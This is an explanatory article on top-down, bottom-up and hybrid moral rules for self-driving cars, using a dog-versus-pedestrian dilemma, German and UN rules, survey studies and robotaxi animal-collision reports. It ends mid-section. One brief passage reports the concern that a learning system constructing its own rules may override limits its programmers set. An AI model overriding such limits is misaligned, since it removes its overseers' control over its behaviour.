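# Top-down and bottom-up ethical rules for self-driving cars

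## What do "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for all or part of a journey, with no person at the controls. On most trips the safest manoeuvre is obvious. Occasionally every manoeuvre causes or risks harm, as when the car will hit a dog if it brakes in its lane and may hit a pedestrian if it swerves. The car then needs a way to rank harms. It will have one even if nobody deliberately chose it, because selecting one path over another in effect ranks their outcomes.

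Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral priorities into machines, commonly classify designs by where those priorities come from. In a top-down approach, people state the moral rules or theory in advance and build the car to apply them. In a bottom-up approach, the car learns its priorities from examples, human judgments or trial and error. A hybrid approach combines written rules with learned behaviour.

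### From sensors to steering

The car first perceives its surroundings using cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software uses their data to find the lanes and estimate the position and speed of each vehicle, person and animal. It then predicts where each of them may go next, usually with a probability for each possibility. Software called the trajectory planner generates possible paths for the car over the next few seconds and picks one. Controllers then turn the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems use a single neural network trained to handle most of the steps from camera images to a path, which makes the stages harder to tell apart.

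Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, divide any robot's work into obtaining information, analysing it, generating alternative actions, selecting one and performing it. They place the ethical decisions in generating the alternatives and selecting among them, since a moral theory can grade the options at that point. This seems slightly too narrow for a car. If the perception software recognises pedestrians in dark clothing half a second late, the planner has fewer ways to avoid hitting them, whatever moral theory it uses.

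Engineers can put a moral priority into this machinery as a constraint, as a cost or through training data.

A constraint rules out certain paths. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that constraints may be very specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or very abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"). They add that engineers must also decide whether a constraint is hard, meaning the machine never violates it, or soft, meaning the machine may relax it in pursuit of other goals. According to an article from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, manufacturers have generally declined to program their cars to choose who lives and who dies, and have developed rules such as responsibility-sensitive safety, a specific constraint that requires the car to keep a certain distance around itself. If every road user followed those rules,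 there would be no collisions.

A cost function rules out no path but gives each one a score. The planner adds up penalties for hard braking, lost time, closeness to other road users and probable injury, and chooses the path with the lowest total. Moral priorities then depend on the relative sizes of the penalties, for example how many dented bumpers equal one broken leg. These numbers are less neutral than they look. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and this reward is a cost with its sign reversed. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that such rewards fit most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an action make it right or wrong. It proposes instead a learned set of reasons and duties, with priorities among them for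 cases in which the machine cannot fulfil them all.

A priority learned from training data doesn't have to appear in the code. If a developer trains a network on recordings of careful drivers, who give cyclists plenty of room, the network will tend to do the same, even though nobody specified a distance. If the recordings were of hurried drivers instead, the network would give cyclists less room.

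### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The three-way division took its usual form in *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which set out the strategies and the different standards of success that suit each. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) traces the underlying idea to work by James Gips in 1991 and by Allen and others in 2000. *Artificial Morality* describes a top-down approach as "turning explicit theories of moral behavior into algorithms", and a bottom-up approach as one that tries to "train or evolve agents whose behavior emulates morally praiseworthy human behavior". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) used this scheme to classify 48 ethical machines and called it the most influential one in the field.

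The guidelines drawn up by a German government committee are a top-down example. According to IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans*, a car facing an unavoidable collision must strike an animal or damage property if that prevents injury to a person, and it may not choose between people by age or physical condition. An engineer could turn the first of these rules into a test that the planner applies to every candidate path. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) observes that this approach comes easily to engineers because computers are good at following rules and maximising functions. Fisher, List and colleagues note another advantage in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists. When the moral reasoning is explicit, engineers can in principle prove mathematically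 that it works as they intended. But the rules are hard to write, because moral principles are often vague, they conflict, and they depend on context. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) estimates that a car with a rule book would need nearly 200 rules, ordered in a few different ways, to suit a particular locality.

A bottom-up developer might instead show people pairs of simulated manoeuvres, ask which is better, train a network to predict their answers, and use those predictions to score the planner's paths. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a similar component that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's stated preferences between its outputs. For Fisher and colleagues, the main attraction of training is that nobody has to formalise morality first. The drawbacks they list are that learning is slow and error-prone,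 that it needs a convincing set of examples when even moral philosophers disagree about the right answers, and that the machine may be unable to explain its choices. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) raises another concern, specific to cars, that a system constructing its own rules may override the limits its programmers set.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish between values as what people happen to prefer and values as ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. A bottom-up system that learns from a record of preferences has evidence of values in the first sense, but the record supports ethical principles only if there is some reason to think the people in the sample were judging well.

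The line between top-down and bottom-up is not always clear. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, allow a bottom-up design to start from a moral theory, provided the theory specifies only the task and not how the machine performs it. Two engineers, for example, might both want to minimise injuries. One writes a formula that computes the likely injuries on each path and selects the lowest figure, which is top-down. The other penalises a simulated car for every injury, so that it learns over millions of runs how to avoid them. This second design is bottom-up by their definition, even though a person wrote the penalty. *The Ethical Decision Head* is a similar case, since it applies its training under two moral theories, utilitarianism, understood as minimising casualties, and Kantianism, which forbids using people merely as instruments.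 It seems best to treat the two approaches as ends of a continuum, as *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) does.

Hybrids combine top-down and bottom-up methods. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a version in which the machine learns some of the information a moral theory requires, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and then applies the theory top-down. For example, a network trained on crash records could estimate how badly each path would injure a pedestrian, and the car could then use a written rule to choose a path. Tolmeijer and colleagues also use "hybrid" for a machine that combines moral theories, such as one that follows duties but maximises welfare when the duties conflict. If people wrote both parts, that machine is still top-down in the sense used here.

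Research has shifted along this continuum. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that most early work was top-down, that work using reinforcement learning had grown since 2020, and that the newer systems usually follow no particular moral theory.

### Whom do the rules favour?

Nothing so far settles whose safety comes first. A life-first rule ranks human life, inside or outside the car, above animals and property. An occupant-first rule ranks the people in the car above people outside it. A company-first rule minimises harm to the manufacturer, such as repair bills, payouts and bad publicity. A design might also protect the car itself, which in practice often means protecting whoever pays for it.

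These are differences in content, and any of the methods above can implement any of them. For a related reason, Tolmeijer and colleagues decline a proposal to add "personal values" as a fourth category beside top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. They consider the choice of values "somewhat orthogonal" to the other three, since machines of every type can embody different principles.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics show that top-down designs can have very different priorities. A robot must not harm humans or allow them to come to harm; it must obey orders unless that conflicts with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. This top-down design puts human life first. If self-protection came first instead, the design would still be top-down, but the robot would save itself at a human's expense.

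The table gives an example for each combination. Both examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| | Human life first | Occupants, manufacturer or car first |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people** | The German guidelines: strike an animal or damage property if that prevents injury to a person | A setting that preserves the occupants' lives above everyone else's, or a rule to take the path with the lowest legal liability |
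| **Learned by the machine** | *The Ethical Decision Head*, where training on human feedback aims at the fewest casualties | A planner that learns in simulation from a penalty for repair bills and compensation payments, and so steers towards whatever is cheapest to hit |

The table treats whether a priority is top-down or bottom-up as separate from whether it puts life first or favours the occupants, the maker and the car. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because public bodies write rules for publication, and they answer to pedestrians as well as to car buyers. The rules that *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* discusses, for example, give priority to human life and reject cars that "unconditionally save the driver". Commercial pressures seldom appear as published principles. Buyers may prefer a car that protects them, and a manufacturer has to pay for recalls and settlements. These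 pressures can influence many small engineering decisions, such as which complaints to fix first or which test results count as a success, and the resulting priority looks bottom-up.

But this is at most a tendency in who writes the rules. A manufacturer can write an occupant-first rule into the planner, and a regulator could commission training data that rewards protecting pedestrians. A car that learns from human behaviour won't reliably learn to favour its occupants either. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports a virtual driving experiment in which participants' choices fitted a utilitarian strategy even when this meant sacrificing themselves. The participants were in no real danger, so the finding is weak evidence about what they would do on a real road, but it does show that a car could learn from human choices without learning to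 put its occupants first.

*Contextualizing Artificially Intelligent Morality* (Roberts, 2023) adds a "political" sense to the technical one, in which top-down ethics comes from governments and corporations and bottom-up ethics comes from the public. In this political sense, a company-first rule would be top-down rather than bottom-up, almost by definition.

The distinction matters for oversight. A regulator who suspects that a car has a written rule to protect its occupants first can ask to see the rule. If the car learned to do this instead, the priority may not appear in any line of code, and the regulator would have to infer it from the car's behavior across many tests.

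### How strongly does the favoured group win?

A rule that names whom to favour still leaves open how much the others count. Under a strict ranking, which philosophers call lexical priority, no amount of a lower good can outweigh any amount of a higher one. Asimov's laws have this form. The main alternative is to compare expected harm: multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability, then add up the results. If path *x* could cause harms with severities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

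*H*(*x*) = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

and the planner takes the path with the lowest *H*. Suppose, with severity scores invented for illustration, that the car has two options:

- Path A certainly damages a parked car (severity 2): 1 × 2 = 2.
- Path B has a 1% chance of killing a cyclist (severity 100): 0.01 × 100 = 1.

A car that minimises expected harm would take path B. Under a strict ranking with human life on top, it would take path A if the ranking covers risks of death as well as certain deaths, which someone has to decide.

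Raising the cyclist's score to 1,000 would reverse the first verdict, since path B would then total 10. The calculation still wouldn't be a strict ranking, because a small enough probability, or enough parked cars, would reverse it again. The same is true of a scheme in the World Economic Forum's *Should we trust driverless cars to keep us out of danger?* (2015), which gives each human 10 points, each cat four and each dog two, and sends the car down the route with the lowest total. Six dogs score 12, so the car would hit one person to spare them. Under a strict ranking of people above animals, the car would spare the person no matter how many dogs were on the other route.

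## What should the car do if sparing a dog endangers a pedestrian?

In the simplest case, a car with a life-first rule should brake in its lane and hit the dog. Some other rules lead to a different answer, and fairly small changes to the facts reverse the answer under the life-first rule.

### Working through the case

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a dog runs into its lane 15 m ahead. The software needs 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road. These figures are illustrative.

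At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car covers about 4.2 m before the brakes act, which leaves 10.8 m to the dog. The usual formula for constant braking gives its speed *v* on reaching the dog:

*v*² = 13.9² − 2 × 7 × 10.8 ≈ 42

So *v* is about 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. The car would have needed about 18 m to stop. From 45 km/h, it would have stopped just short of the dog, and there would have been no dilemma.

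The other option is to swerve, which misses the dog but has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian at the side of the road. We assume for now that neither manoeuvre endangers anyone else, including the people in the car. We also assume that hitting the dog causes $2,000 of damage to the car and hitting the pedestrian causes $5,000.

| Rule | Brake in lane | Swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-first (fewest people hit) | 0 people | 0.10 people | Brake |
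| Occupant-first | No danger to occupants | No danger to occupants | Tie |
| Repair cost alone | $2,000 | 10% × $5,000 = $500 | Swerve |
| Company cost, with a $3 million payout for a death | $2,000 | 10% × $3,005,000 = $300,500, if every pedestrian hit dies | Brake |

An occupant-first rule doesn't decide this case, because neither option threatens the occupants. If passenger comfort comes next in the planner's cost function, the car will make the gentler manoeuvre, even if that endangers the pedestrian.

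A car that minimises only repair costs swerves, because a certain $2,000 bill is worse than a 10% chance of a $5,000 one. Including the $3 million payout for a death makes braking cheaper if more than one in 200 of the pedestrians hit would die. At exactly one in 200, the expected payout is 10% × 0.5% × $3 million = $1,500, which together with $500 of expected repairs equals the $2,000 cost of hitting the dog.

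So the company-first rule can lead to the same choice as the life-first rule, but whether it does depends on prices. With the table's figures, swerving towards the pedestrian would be cheaper for the company if the dog's death cost it an extra $300,000 in lost business.

### Changing the facts

Perception software often attaches probabilities to its labels. Suppose that in poor light it gives an 80% chance that the shape ahead is a dog and a 20% chance that it is a crouching child. The expected number of people hit is now 0.20 for braking in lane and 0.10 for swerving, so the life-first car should swerve. The two numbers are equal when the chance of a child is 10%.

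It therefore matters morally whether the perception software passes on the probability of each label or only the most likely label. If it passes on only the most likely one, the planner receives "dog", brakes in lane, and hits a child in one out of five such cases. The life-first rule would be the same in both designs.

Counting the people hit also leaves out how badly they would be hurt. A braking car would reach the child at about 23 km/h. A swerving car might reach the pedestrian faster, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip for braking. If the pedestrian's injuries would be more than twice as bad as the child's, braking would cause less expected harm after all.

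The size of the animal matters too. Berk (2024) points out in the *Wall Street Journal* article *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* that moose and deer can endanger a car's occupants as well as the car. Suppose that hitting a moose, even after braking, carries a 5% chance of seriously injuring the car's only occupant. The occupant-first rule would favour swerving, but a life-first rule that counts everyone equally would still favour braking, because swerving carries a 10% risk for the pedestrian. At a higher speed the occupant's risk might be 30%, and then both rules would favour swerving.

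Finally, braking isn't always safe for people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025), a dog entered the road in front of one of its driverless taxis in Phoenix in December 2025, and the taxi slowed and began moving into the rightmost lane to yield. A car behind then hit the taxi, and the taxi's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries.

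The report doesn't establish fault, and following drivers must normally leave room. But the taxi slowed down to spare a dog, and a person was hurt. Under a strict ranking that counted every risk to people, the planner would have had to account for the car behind before slowing down for the dog.

A dog in the road may also mean that a person is nearby. In June 2026 a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco, and a Waymo taxi slowed and moved left but still hit it. According to the company's report to NHTSA (2026), the dog's leash ended up under the front right tyre. The report mentions no owner, but the leash suggests that someone had been walking the dog, and owners tend to run after their dogs. That possibility is another reason for a car to slow down and a reason for it to be cautious about swerving.

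### How much should an animal count?

If sparing the dog would endanger nobody, the moral question is fairly easy. Misselhorn argues in *Artificial Moral Agents* that even a robot vacuum cleaner faces a moral decision when a ladybird is in its way, because it is wrong to kill or harm animals without a reason. That premise is modest enough for most people to accept, and it is enough to justify braking for a dog on an empty road.

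The machine ethicist Oliver Bendel has designed a robot vacuum cleaner on this principle. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) represents its choices as an annotated decision tree. The robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how large it is. The suction can't harm an animal as big as a cat, but it can harm a ladybird, so the robot stops for one. The designer records the moral reasons for each branch beside it, along with any reasons of cost or operational safety. This is a top-down design, and anyone who disagrees with it can find the branch they object to.

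Bendel suggests that cars could similarly slow down for hedgehogs and toads "if the traffic situation allows". A car's decision tree might check whether the object is an animal, whether it could injure the occupants, whether another vehicle is close behind, and whether the next lane is empty. Bendel considers it much less problematic to grade animals by size or species than to grade people. A designer could therefore treat a toad and a dog differently without claiming a right to rank a child above an old man.

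The condition about traffic makes the animal's claim subordinate to human safety. It doesn't settle how small a risk to people is enough to override that claim. Let *w* be the badness of a dog's death compared with a person's, so that *w* = 0.1 means ten dogs count as much as one person. Let *p* be the chance that the swerving car hits the pedestrian, *a* the chance that a pedestrian hit in this way dies, and *b* the chance that the dog dies if the car brakes in lane. Counting only deaths, a car that minimises expected harm swerves when

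*b* × *w* > *p* × *a*

If every collision is fatal and *p* is 10%, the car swerves whenever *w* is above 0.1. The World Economic Forum's points scheme sets *w* at 0.2, so with these probabilities the car would swerve towards the pedestrian. If instead collisions killed half the dogs and a fifth of the pedestrians, the threshold would fall to 0.04, or one twenty-fifth of a person.

Someone who finds that result unacceptable could lower *w* or adopt a strict ranking, as the German guidelines do. At *w* = 0.001, assuming every collision is fatal, the car would swerve only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian were below one in a thousand. The low weight and the strict ranking give the same result in the original dog case but differ on ordinary roads, where almost any manoeuvre carries some tiny risk to somebody. Under a strict ranking, a car that counted every such risk would hardly ever brake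 for an animal when traffic was following, so a workable ranking needs a threshold below which the car ignores the risk.

One argument for a strict ranking of people above dogs is that swerving transfers the danger from a dog already in the car's path to a pedestrian who was safe. A person could care a great deal about dogs and still think that wrong. But braking for an animal also transfers some danger, to the people in the car and behind it, and few people think it wrong to brake gently for a dog. The objection to transferring danger seems strong when the risk is 10% and weak when it is one in a million, which is roughly how a weighing approach would treat it.

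The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted by Berk, thinks the goal should be "to minimize the harm that is caused" to all animals, human and nonhuman. He worries that programmers will be "speciesist", meaning biased towards humans and their pets. Minimising harm across species allows a person's death to count for more than a dog's, since a person may lose more by dying. But it rules out setting *w* at zero, or valuing a fox less than a dog merely because nobody owns the fox. As a pragmatist, Singer would accept a car biased towards humans and pets if the alternative were one programmed with no concern for animals.

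Singer and Tse (2022) argue in *AI ethics* that the field has largely neglected AI's effects on animals. In a later presentation, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse (2023) report that seven of more than 200 papers and books on AI, AI ethics and alignment discussed animals. Only one of 72 sets of AI principles, from the Serbian government, mentioned them. These counts show neglect, but a defender of the strict ranking could reply that it is justified.

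Singer and Tse's argument about cars is harder to dismiss because it works even for someone who would always put the pedestrian first, since sparing most animals on the road wouldn't endanger a pedestrian. Human drivers already kill animals, often because they can't react in time. A car with faster reactions and better night vision could avoid some of those deaths, so *AI ethics* describes self-driving cars as "a potential solution to an old ethical problem". The paper adds that this solution brings new responsibilities. If a developer could train its software to recognise hedgehogs at little cost and doesn't, the developer is partly responsible for the resulting deaths.

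Bendel and Singer differ on who should choose the weights. Bendel is content for buyers to choose a vacuum cleaner that suits their own morality, much as they choose organic food, but only for machines used in homes and gardens. Singer doesn't want to leave such decisions about cars to the market and favours expert input and regulation. Singer's position seems right for public roads, because the pedestrian bears the risk and had no part in buying the car.

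### Would people save a pet or a stranger?

Some people would save an animal over a person, at least in hypothetical dilemmas. Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine a bus about to hit a pet and a person, with time to save only one. The person was a foreign tourist, a hometown stranger, a distant cousin, a best friend, a grandparent or a sibling. Participants considered each of these people twice, once against their own pet and once against someone else's.

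To save their own pet, 40.2% of participants would let a tourist die, compared with 12.6% for someone else's pet. Participants were less willing to save the pet when the person was closer to them. About 2% overall chose the pet over a grandparent or sibling, although the paper's breakdown by sex implies 3–4%. Women were more likely than men to choose their own pet over the tourist (44.9% versus 30.1%).

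The sample overrepresented people fond of animals. About three-quarters owned a pet, and the researchers recruited some participants through a social website for pet owners. Women made up 68% of the sample, but this matters less because weighting men and women equally would lower the 40.2% only to about 37.5%.

Of the participants who saved the tourist and explained why, 91.9% wrote that human life is more valuable than animal life. Of those who saved their pet, 59.7% cited their bond with it, and only 1.9% held that an animal's life is as important as a human's. Another 27% made excuses that shifted responsibility elsewhere, such as saying the tourist should have been smart enough to get out of the way, which Topolski and colleagues call "moral scapegoating". Most people who chose their pet were therefore expressing attachment, so their answers are poor evidence that dogs in general have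 a high moral weight.

Since a robotaxi has no pet, the closer comparison is the 12.6% who said they would save a stranger's animal. Even that isn't very close, because in the experiment the one not saved was certain to die. Someone who would save the tourist might still accept a one-in-a-thousand risk to a pedestrian to spare a dog. Topolski and colleagues also caution that people's actual behaviour may differ greatly from what they say they would do.

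Earlier work fits the same pattern. In a 2002 study by Cohen, which Topolski and colleagues summarise, seven of 16 people said they would rescue their pet first from a capsized boat, and five said their partner. But the 16 came from a New York veterinary clinic and were mostly childless women. In 1993, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen tested animals that didn't belong to the participants and found a strong preference for saving humans. The Moral Machine, a large online survey of crash dilemmas, found the same preference. If a developer trained a car on human choices, the answer it learned would depend heavily on whether the dog in the question belonged to the person answering.

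### What Waymo says about animals

David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, told Berk that for large animals the company prioritises reducing the risk of injury to people, through avoidance manoeuvres. For small animals such as chipmunks and birds, he said, the software takes into account that braking or evasive action can itself be dangerous.

On this account, the car avoids a moose because the moose could hurt people, and it may not brake for a chipmunk because braking could hurt people. That is consistent with a life-first rule, but also with giving animals no weight at all, since Margines mentioned no benefit to the animals. Dogs fall between the two cases because they are usually too small to threaten the occupants but large enough for sensors to detect, and many people would be upset to hit one. Berk raises the question of midsize animals and possible pets but reports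 no answer from the company.

### Collisions with animals

Waymo's crash reports suggest that its cars try to spare animals, including some that pose little danger to anyone inside. In January 2026, one car slowed for a raccoon on a Texas road before hitting it, according to a report to NHTSA (2026) that lists a speed of 49 mph (79 km/h). In Los Angeles that May, another slowed for a domestic animal that ran into an intersection but also hit it, at a listed speed of 28 mph (45 km/h) (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo told NHTSA (2024) that in San Francisco in August 2024, a car braked heavily and its tyre touched a small dog just as the car was coming to a stop, after which the dog ran back to the pavement. The company later received notice of an injury.

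These are versions of the dog case without the pedestrian. The cars seem to have tried to avoid the animal but run out of room. Waymo gave a similar account of a dog its car killed in San Francisco in May 2023, telling Fortune (2023) that the system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid hitting it. A different moral ranking wouldn't have saved these animals, though a lower speed might have.

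Other reports don't mention braking. In September 2025, a Waymo in Austin hit what appeared to be a cat that came out from behind a parked vehicle, according to a report to NHTSA (2025). In May 2026, another hit a deer that ran into its lane in Burlingame, California. The report to NHTSA (2026) lists a speed of 48 mph (77 km/h), damage to the car and no injuries, though the passenger wasn't wearing a seat belt. The narratives are short, and the cars may well have braked. Still, a deer is the kind of animal for which Margines described avoidance manoeuvres.

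On 30 November 2025 a Waymo carrying a family hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed the collision to KTVU (*Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*). The city's animal control agency had received an unconfirmed report that the owners had the dog put down. In what appears to be the matching report to NHTSA (2025), the animal was in the car's lane, and there is no mention of the car slowing. A passenger wrote on Reddit that the dog had been rolling around in the street. He tried to stop the car afterwards but couldn't work out how, and it kept going. He wasn't sure a human driver would have avoided the dog, but thought a human would have responded differently to a bump followed by screaming.

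In the most contested case, on 27 October 2025, a Waymo ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo first said that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). But security footage that Mission Local later obtained shows that the cat was under the stationary car for about 25 seconds, while a woman crouched by the front tyre and tried to get it out. The car drove off within seconds of her stepping back.

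Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, attributed the death to a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of view. Cummings told Mission Local that the cars can't see a human or an animal underneath them and immediately stop tracking it. This is an outside expert's diagnosis, and Waymo didn't respond to the outlet's requests for the onboard video. If it is correct, the car's moral priorities were irrelevant, because its planner wasn't taking the cat into account. Waiting a little longer would have put nobody at risk.

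KitKat's death also shows how a company-first rule could value an animal highly. Neighbours built a street memorial, and a member of the city's governing board called on the state legislature to give counties a say over self-driving cars. A manufacturer that included such reactions in its costs might value a well-loved cat far above a raccoon, although the two may suffer equally.

A car operated by Avride, another self-driving company, killed a duck in Austin on 31 March 2026. According to the company's report to NHTSA (2026), the duck was lying in the road and the car drove straight ahead at 15 mph (24 km/h). With the same reaction time and braking as in the dog case, a car at that speed stops in just over 5 m, so Avride's car could probably have stopped if it had recognised the duck in time. It is unclear from the report whether the software failed to detect the duck or detected it and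 didn't stop the car. Avride confirmed a "wildlife collision" to Axios (*Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, 2026) and paused testing around the nearby lake. It later removed nearby streets from its operating area (AI Incident Database, 2026), which protects the ducks there without anyone having to decide how much their lives matter.

These records can't show how often robotaxis spare animals, since a car that stops safely for a dog usually generates no crash report. The companies write the narratives themselves, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified. The severity field is also designed to record human injuries, so Waymo's reports of injured dogs appear under "Property Damage. No Injured Reported".

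The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counts at least 14 Waymo collisions with animals between mid-2021 and late 2025, five of them fatal to the animal. Without the distance driven and a comparable count for human drivers, that total doesn't show whether the cars avoid animals better or worse than people do. The center, an animal welfare group, has asked for a law requiring self-driving cars to brake for cats and other small animals. Without exceptions, such a law would require braking even with another car close behind, as in Phoenix. Bendel's condition about traffic would avoid that, but regulators would have to specify how close the following car must be before the self-driving car should no longer brake for the animal.

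## What do rules that put human life first require, and where do they fail?

Under all the rules that put human life first, the car should brake in the dog case, but the rules differ in almost everything else. Some rank harms to people, animals and property, while others describe careful driving without ranking harms. The rules that rank harms share a serious flaw in how they treat tiny risks to people.

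### Asimov's laws rewritten for cars

Engineers have built a robot that follows a version of Asimov's laws. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes an "ethical layer" that supplements a robot's existing controller. It also describes a minimal version that its designers tested on a real robot.

Asimov's first law is harder to apply to a car, because the car would have to know which of its actions will injure people. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that cars will have this ability soon. A car's sensors may not reveal a person's posture, for example, or whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. They therefore replace harm with collision and propose three laws, which in shortened form are:

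1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first law.
3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break the first or second law.

They also drop Asimov's duty to prevent harm that the robot didn't cause. A car doesn't have to drive into the path of a runaway lorry to shield a pedestrian, because its only responsibility is to avoid causing a collision.

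The car only has to sort objects into classes to follow these laws, which Gerdes and Thornton considered possible with the sensors of 2016. They accept that the results will sometimes be worse overall, since the car might avoid a pedestrian's minor injury by causing extensive property damage that costs society more. They think people might tolerate this in return for cars that clearly respect human life.

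But the classes are crude. A dog falls under the third law along with lamp posts and cardboard boxes, so the car would hit the dog to avoid a gentle bump with an empty parked car. A motorcyclist has about as little protection as a cyclist but may count as "another vehicle". The laws also never mention the people inside the car, so it would steer into a concrete pillar, which could kill them, to avoid tapping the bumper of the car ahead. Engineers could add a class for each of these problems, but every new class would again require some judgement about harm.

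Asimov's second law requires robots to obey people, which raises the question of whether a self-driving car should always hand over control when told to. Every self-driving car Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to a human driver. Asimov ranked human life above human commands, so a car that followed his ranking would refuse to hand over to someone who wanted to swerve around the dog towards the pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton don't settle whether a car should ever hand over just before a collision. The car can see in every direction and probably sees better in the dark. The person may understand the scene better, but may have been reading a moment earlier.

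### The German rules

The German guidelines on animals and property come from the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The transport minister appointed the commission, and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

Its 20 rules start with prevention. Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, such as by improving sensors and brakes or by limiting the cars to traffic they can handle. In the dog case, approaching 5 km/h slower would have prevented the dilemma.

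Rule 7, which puts people above animals and property, applies to emergencies that happen despite precautions. Since it covers injuries as well as deaths, preventing a person's broken wrist takes priority over saving a dog's life.

The Ethics Commission, however, places animals above property, reasoning that animals are sentient and people therefore have a duty to protect them from harm. If a car can rule out injury to people, it should put protecting "highly developed animals" ahead of preventing ordinary property damage. The car could scrape a parked vehicle to avoid hitting a dog, which Gerdes and Thornton's laws would forbid.

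Rule 9 bars choosing between people by personal characteristics. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, or sacrificing some people to save others. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

Germany turned some of these rules into law in 2021. The main provision, as translated in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm. When harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. When every option harms human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The provision matters for real services because Germany already permits robotaxis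 in principle, as *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) reports.

The legislators left out the ban on offsetting victims, but they also didn't require cars to save the larger number of people. A decree in 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their owners' safety first. Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives must not give those people's protection lower priority than the occupants'. The rule leaves open whether both groups count equally or the people outside the car come first.

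### Rules that ask for careful driving

Other rules restrict what a car may do in an emergency without ranking the possible victims. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists three conditions under which such a car may swerve to avoid a collision:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
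- Swerving doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- Swerving doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

In the dog case, the car would fail the first condition, because braking endangers nobody and swerving might injure the pedestrian. It would therefore brake, as under the German rules. The comparison wouldn't include the dog's life unless a dog counted as a road user.

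If a child were in the lane instead of the dog, the answer would be less clear. If braking would almost certainly hit the child and swerving had a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian, swerving would be safer overall. But the second condition rules out a swerve that causes a collision, and it doesn't specify how likely a collision must be before a swerve is ruled out.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more general standard. It requires the government to prepare safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. A careful driver would presumably brake for the dog and not swerve towards the pedestrian. But the Act does not rank people, animals and property, so an engineer would have to infer this from what people expect of good drivers.

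| Rules | Do they rank harms? | Person or dog | One person or another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerdes and Thornton | Yes, by type of collision | Hit the dog | Pedestrians and cyclists before people in vehicles |
| Ethics Commission | Yes: people, then highly developed animals, then property | Hit the dog | No distinction by personal features and no offsetting |
| German law and decree | Partly: human life comes first | Hit the dog if a human life is at stake | No weighing by personal characteristics, and occupants may not come before others |
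| UN Regulation 157 | No | Brake unless swerving is at least as safe for people | The same conditions on swerving |
| Britain's 2024 Act | No | Drive as safely as a careful and competent driver | No specific rule |

### How small a risk should count?

Suppose a self-driving car has a dog ahead of it, a van following it, and nobody at the roadside. Braking hard would save the dog but add a one-in-a-million chance that the van hits the car and injures someone. Braking gently would add no risk to people but kill the dog.

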